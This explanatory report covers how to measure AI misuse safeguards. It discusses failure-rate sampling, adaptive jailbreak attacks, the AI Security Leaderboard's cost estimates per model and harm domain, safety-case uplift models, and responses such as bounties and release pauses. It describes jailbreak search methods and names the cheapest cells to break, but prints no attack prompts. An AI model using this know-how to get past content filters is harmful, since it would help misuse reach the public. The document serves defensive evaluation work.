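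The table also leaves out harms that nobody thought of and combinations of routes, such as a photo of a Spanish letter or an instruction planted in a file that the assistant retrieves late in a long conversation. Six routes make 15 pairs, so testing every pair for every harm would add 150 cells. The bank can instead run ten tests on each of the most worrying combinations, which would reveal a complete failure but not a moderate one.

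Most operators can't run enough test prompts to reliably detect very rare failures. A footnote in IMDA's guide estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts per risk category, but the formula above gives about 92,000. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing even one such failure is only 63%. At that failure rate, an assistant that handles a million risky requests a year would fail about 100 times.

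A bad result doesn't always rule out release either. Goh and colleagues point out that other measures, such as requiring users to log in, can make attacks less likely. But a login would do little about honest customers who ask for investment advice, so the bank should count it only in the rows where it helps.

If a filter blocks all 300 test requests of one kind, testers can estimate an upper limit on how often requests of that kind get through. The test doesn't measure how long a determined attacker would need to find a kind that the filter misses.

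## Testing against attackers who adapt

A filter can pass a fixed test and still have a weakness that an attacker will find and reuse. Suppose someone can disguise a request to the bank's assistant in 1,000 ways, and the filter always recognises 995 of them and never the other five. Its miss rate on a randomly chosen disguise is 0.5%, and a test with 300 random disguises would find no misses 22% of the time. An attacker who tries the disguises in random order will reach one of the five after about 167 attempts on average. If the attacker then keeps using that disguise, every request gets through, and the filter's miss rate against that attacker rises from 0.5% to 100%.

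The search is even shorter if the attacker learns from refusals. Fixed tests become easier to pass over time. Developers repair their filters against publicly circulating attacks, as Timm, Struppek and colleagues point out in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but the idea behind an attack may still work in a new form. A test made of well-known prompts can therefore show an improvement even when the filters are hardly more difficult to bypass.

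In adaptive testing, the tester changes the attack in response to what the filter blocks. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues) reports that an open-source set of filters let through none of the harmful requests in a fixed test but 71% of them under an attack designed for layered filters. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack beat the strongest filters Anthropic and OpenAI had deployed, though it set off so many flags that an ordinary account would probably have lost access. A test should therefore count flags as well as successful attacks, since monitoring across many requests may catch an attacker the filter misses.

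### Hours, queries and dollars

Adaptive tests usually measure how much effort an attacker needs to succeed. The simplest measure is the time an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. Testers broke the first in 10 minutes using a vulnerability that was already public, but needed more than seven hours and a new jailbreak to break the second.

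Each of those times comes from a single find, so luck could explain part of the difference. If finds occur at random at a steady rate, and two systems are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least k times as long as the first is 1/(1 + k). Seven hours is 42 times as long as 10 minutes, so the chance is about 2%. The second system was probably harder to break, but the true ratio of average times could be far from 42.

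The time also depends on the harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from December 2025, a researcher from the institute says that one model took about five hours to break on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harms. If the bank saw only the biology figure, it would greatly overestimate the model's protection against fraud.

Hours are a poor measure of automated attacks, because an expert can start a program in minutes and leave it to send hundreds of thousands of queries. Counting vulnerabilities per thousand queries accounts for those automated queries. In Anthropic's red-teaming, this rate fell from about 0.019 for the separate filters to 0.005 for the final system. But the rate counts every query equally, and some queries are much more useful than others. Suppose testers find 10 vulnerabilities in 10,000 careful queries, or one per thousand. A program then sends another 990,000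 queries and finds 10 more. The rate falls to 0.02 per thousand, even though the testers now know of twice as many vulnerabilities.

A dollar figure can combine wages, computing and the price of new accounts, and the bank can compare it with what an attacker stands to gain. A method that costs $5,000 to find isn't worth finding for one account with $500 in it, but it is if the method works on a thousand such accounts. Dollar figures are comparable only if they include the same costs, and the best-known ones leave out wages.

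### The AI Security Leaderboard

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in California, launched the AI Security Leaderboard at the end of July 2026. Like the bank's coverage table, it is divided into cells, one for each combination of model and harm domain. The domains are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (counted as one), explosive, and cyber.

Timm and colleagues started with 67 attack techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested each combination on eight harmful requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tested it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on the full set of 72. A combination that worked on at least 75% of the full set counted as a universal jailbreak for that cell.

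Of the 1,000 random combinations, 63 (6%) were universal in at least one domain against Grok 4.5, and 18 (2%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 combinations the expert chose, 385 (77%) worked against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/n rule, finding none in 1,000 random combinations means that fewer than about 0.3% of all combinations work, but that could still be as many as 300,000 of the 100 million.

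To turn these results into dollars, Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tests one combination at a time. The attacker tries it on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than half, and otherwise continues to 103 requests to confirm that it is universal. The search stops at the first combination that passes. In simplified form, the expected cost is

cost = c × (8 + 95s) × (1/u) × d,

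where c is the price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, and u is the share that pass both. The factor d is at least 1 and rises when the successful combinations are near copies of each other. Ten versions of one idea are harder to come across than ten different ideas.

Suppose an attempt costs $0.05, 10% of combinations pass the first check, 2% pass both, and d is 1.5. The attacker makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average and tries 50 combinations, so the cost is about $66. Running all 103 attempts on every combination would raise the cost to about $386.

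If no combination worked in a cell, Timm and colleagues calculate a minimum cost as if about three had worked, which is the 3/n rule again. They call a cell weak if the cost is below $500, moderate from $500 to $5,000, and strong above $5,000. These are their estimates:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
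| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

Seven of the 20 cells are weak, one is moderate and 12 are strong. The search found nothing in any of the strong cells, and all 12 have the same minimum, so readers can't use the table to rank the models within that band.

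FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), calls cyber Grok's weakest domain and gives a price of $24. But in the table, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed, at $206. The $24 is the total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, while the $206 is the expected cost of finding the first one, adjusted for near copies. If many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on a few ideas, that would explain the difference.

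The strong results for Grok and Gemini in biology are less certain than they look. Timm and colleagues had people label 600 responses and found that their automated grader missed 24% of the real jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. A biological jailbreak that worked every time would therefore score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to count. Even so, 10 of the expert's combinations reached 75% in biology against the older Grok 4.3. Biology also seems to be better defended, since both companies' systems blocked more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model answered, but some working jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted.

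The leaderboard tests whole systems, so a strong score doesn't always mean a strong filter. When no jailbreak was used, Anthropic's system blocked all the harmful requests in every domain before Fable 5 could answer. OpenAI's system blocked most of them in biology and cybersecurity, but only 0% to 20% in the other three domains, where it must have relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol's refusals or on later checks.

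### What the dollar figures assume about the attacker

The cost estimates are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit and pays only for queries. They are too low for someone who would also need the time and skill to build such a toolkit, and who might lose accounts along the way. An expert who knows which techniques tend to work could spend less than the estimates, as the 77% success rate against Grok shows.

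Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, because running them against every cell would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks accounted for most of the remaining successes, while fixed disguises hardly ever worked.

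Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, but experts at the UK AI Security Institute had found one for cyber requests in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, that work would cost $1,200. OpenAI updated the safeguards after the institute's test, so the two teams may have tested different systems. The security company Penligent, citing OpenAI's documentation, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing GPT-5.6 before its release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods.

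A model's band can depend on assumptions about how the attacker works. Without the quick first check, the estimated cost of breaking Gemini in the cyber domain rises from $581 to $6,200, which moves its band there from moderate to strong. If the attacker runs the first check on 20 requests instead of eight, Gemini's median cost over the five domains rises from $393 to $667, which moves the median from weak to moderate. Timm and colleagues varied several such settings and found that the order of the models stayed the same. The leaderboard is therefore more reliable for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

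### From effort to risk

Even if breaking a model's safeguards takes a lot of effort, whether the model is safe to release also depends on how many people would make that effort and how much damage they could do. Clymer and colleagues connect effort to damage in their example safety case, a structured argument that safeguards keep a risk acceptably low.

Their fictional developer records how many harmful requests each red-team member has fulfilled after each hour of work. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the unguarded model's answer. The developer combines the members' records into E(r), the time an attacker spends getting past the safeguards to fulfil r requests.

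The model treats that time as a delay. If an attacker fulfils Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days with an unguarded assistant and r/Q + E(r) days with a guarded one. At those two points the attacker has the same chance of success, p:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The developer calculates R once with the guarded assistant and once with no assistant. The difference, called uplift, must stay below a threshold T, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of financial damage per year.

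Suppose 10 people a year attempt something that takes 30 days with an unguarded assistant, and those who finish have a 5% chance of success. If 40% of them would work for 30 days, we expect 10 × 40% × 5% = 0.2 successes a year. Safeguards add another 30 days, and only 10% would work for 60 days, so expected successes fall to 0.05 a year. Without an assistant, the work takes 120 days and only 2% would last that long, which gives 0.01. The safeguards therefore reduce the assistant's uplift, meaning the successes it adds each year, from 0.19 to 0.04. This reduction comes entirely from people giving up, because anyone patient enough still gets the answers.

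The model assumes that attempts are independent, so every attacker faces the full delay. But if one person publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it, and the uplift in the example returns to nearly 0.19.

The comparison with "no assistant" can also mislead when other companies' models are available. If attackers could get the same help from a rival model for $102, a developer could argue that its own assistant adds very little. Two developers with equally weak safeguards could each make this argument by pointing to the other's model.

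Most of the other inputs are expert guesses. Clymer and colleagues call their method a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. If the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success were each three times what the experts guessed, the risk would be 27 times as high. The developer can choose cautious values, but doing so for every input may keep a useful and reasonably safe product off the market.

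### The one-month grace period

The fictional developer keeps testing after release. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed T, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

Clymer and colleagues say the choice of one month is arbitrary, but they check it with a simulation. In the simulation, once a universal jailbreak appears, the guarded assistant is as helpful to attackers as an unguarded one. Since each attempt takes weeks or months, the risk rises gradually. In their example it passes T after three months, so a one-month response would be fast enough.

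However, the three months begin when the jailbreak appears, while the one month begins when the developer learns of it. If attackers kept the jailbreak secret for more than two months, the developer could use its full month and still be too late.

The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people make an attempt or when they start, which is doubtful if it spreads on social media. If the extra risk grew at a steady rate, tripling the number of attempts would cut the three months to one, and the developer would have no time to spare even if it noticed the jailbreak on the first day.

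The lag is also acceptable only if the harm is slow. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too long if a jailbreak lets someone do serious damage within days, and they leave such cases to future work. The bank has this problem because an account takeover can be over in minutes. It would need an automatic response, such as suspending phone number changes when it detects unusually many of them.

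### Bounties and retesting

A developer can learn about jailbreaks sooner by paying people to report them. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer all five biological safety questions, according to Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026). The offer covered only the desktop version of Codex, so a lack of winners wouldn't show that ChatGPT or the developer interface was secure. Having no winners could also mean few skilled people took part. The result would be informative only if OpenAI reported how many people tried and how much time or how many queries they used.

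The fictional developer in the safety case pays its contractors a wage plus a bonus for getting past the safeguards. It doesn't use testers who own shares in the company, because they would profit from a release. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets if they become cheap enough for a novice. The price on those markets is another measure of attacker effort, and unlike the leaderboard's estimate, it is set by real buyers and sellers.

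Clymer and colleagues suggest testing a repair on more than the reported prompt by editing a known jailbreak into several versions and giving each to a different tester. A new model needs retesting in every domain. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the number of universal jailbreaks produced by the expert's combinations fell from 10 to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains.

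OpenAI reran old jailbreaks against GPT-6 Astra and added new rounds of automated attacks with its latest tools. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search for universal jailbreaks, the equivalent of running 1,000 chips for about a month. The amount of searching doesn't by itself show how strong the safeguards are.

Automated attackers can help with training too. *OpenAI unveils GPT-Red to harden GPT-5.6 against attacks* (Tarre, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI built to find vulnerabilities and then used to train GPT-5.6 against prompt injections. If a developer trains and tests with the same attacker, the model may learn only that attacker's habits, which is the same problem that fixed tests have. The developer in the safety case therefore doesn't train on its red team's queries, except to fix the jailbreaks the team finds.

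### When the filters aren't good enough

If repairs don't work or take too long, a developer can limit who can use the riskiest capabilities. OpenAI says it can reserve GPT-5.6's most sensitive biology and cybersecurity abilities for trusted defenders. This protects against anonymous attackers, but the company must then verify its users, and a stolen account becomes more valuable.

A developer can also hold back the model. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In an essay quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The company also limited its own staff's use of one frontier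 model while it strengthened its monitoring. The release pause has no fixed length and is separate from a six-week delay in training Anthropic's next model, though Johnson's article conflates the two.

Anthropic made this decision even though Claude Fable 5 had strong results in all five of its leaderboard cells. The decision is consistent with those results because a more capable model needs stronger safeguards to keep the risk the same. In the earlier example, suppose a new model raises the chance of success from 5% to 15% for attackers who finish. With the same safeguards, the expected number of successes rises from 0.05 to 0.15 a year. To bring it back to 0.05, the safeguards would have to delay attackers enough that only about 3% persist, instead of 10%.

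In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei doesn't define the standard in hours, dollars or expected harm, so outsiders can't check whether the classifiers meet it when Anthropic resumes releases.
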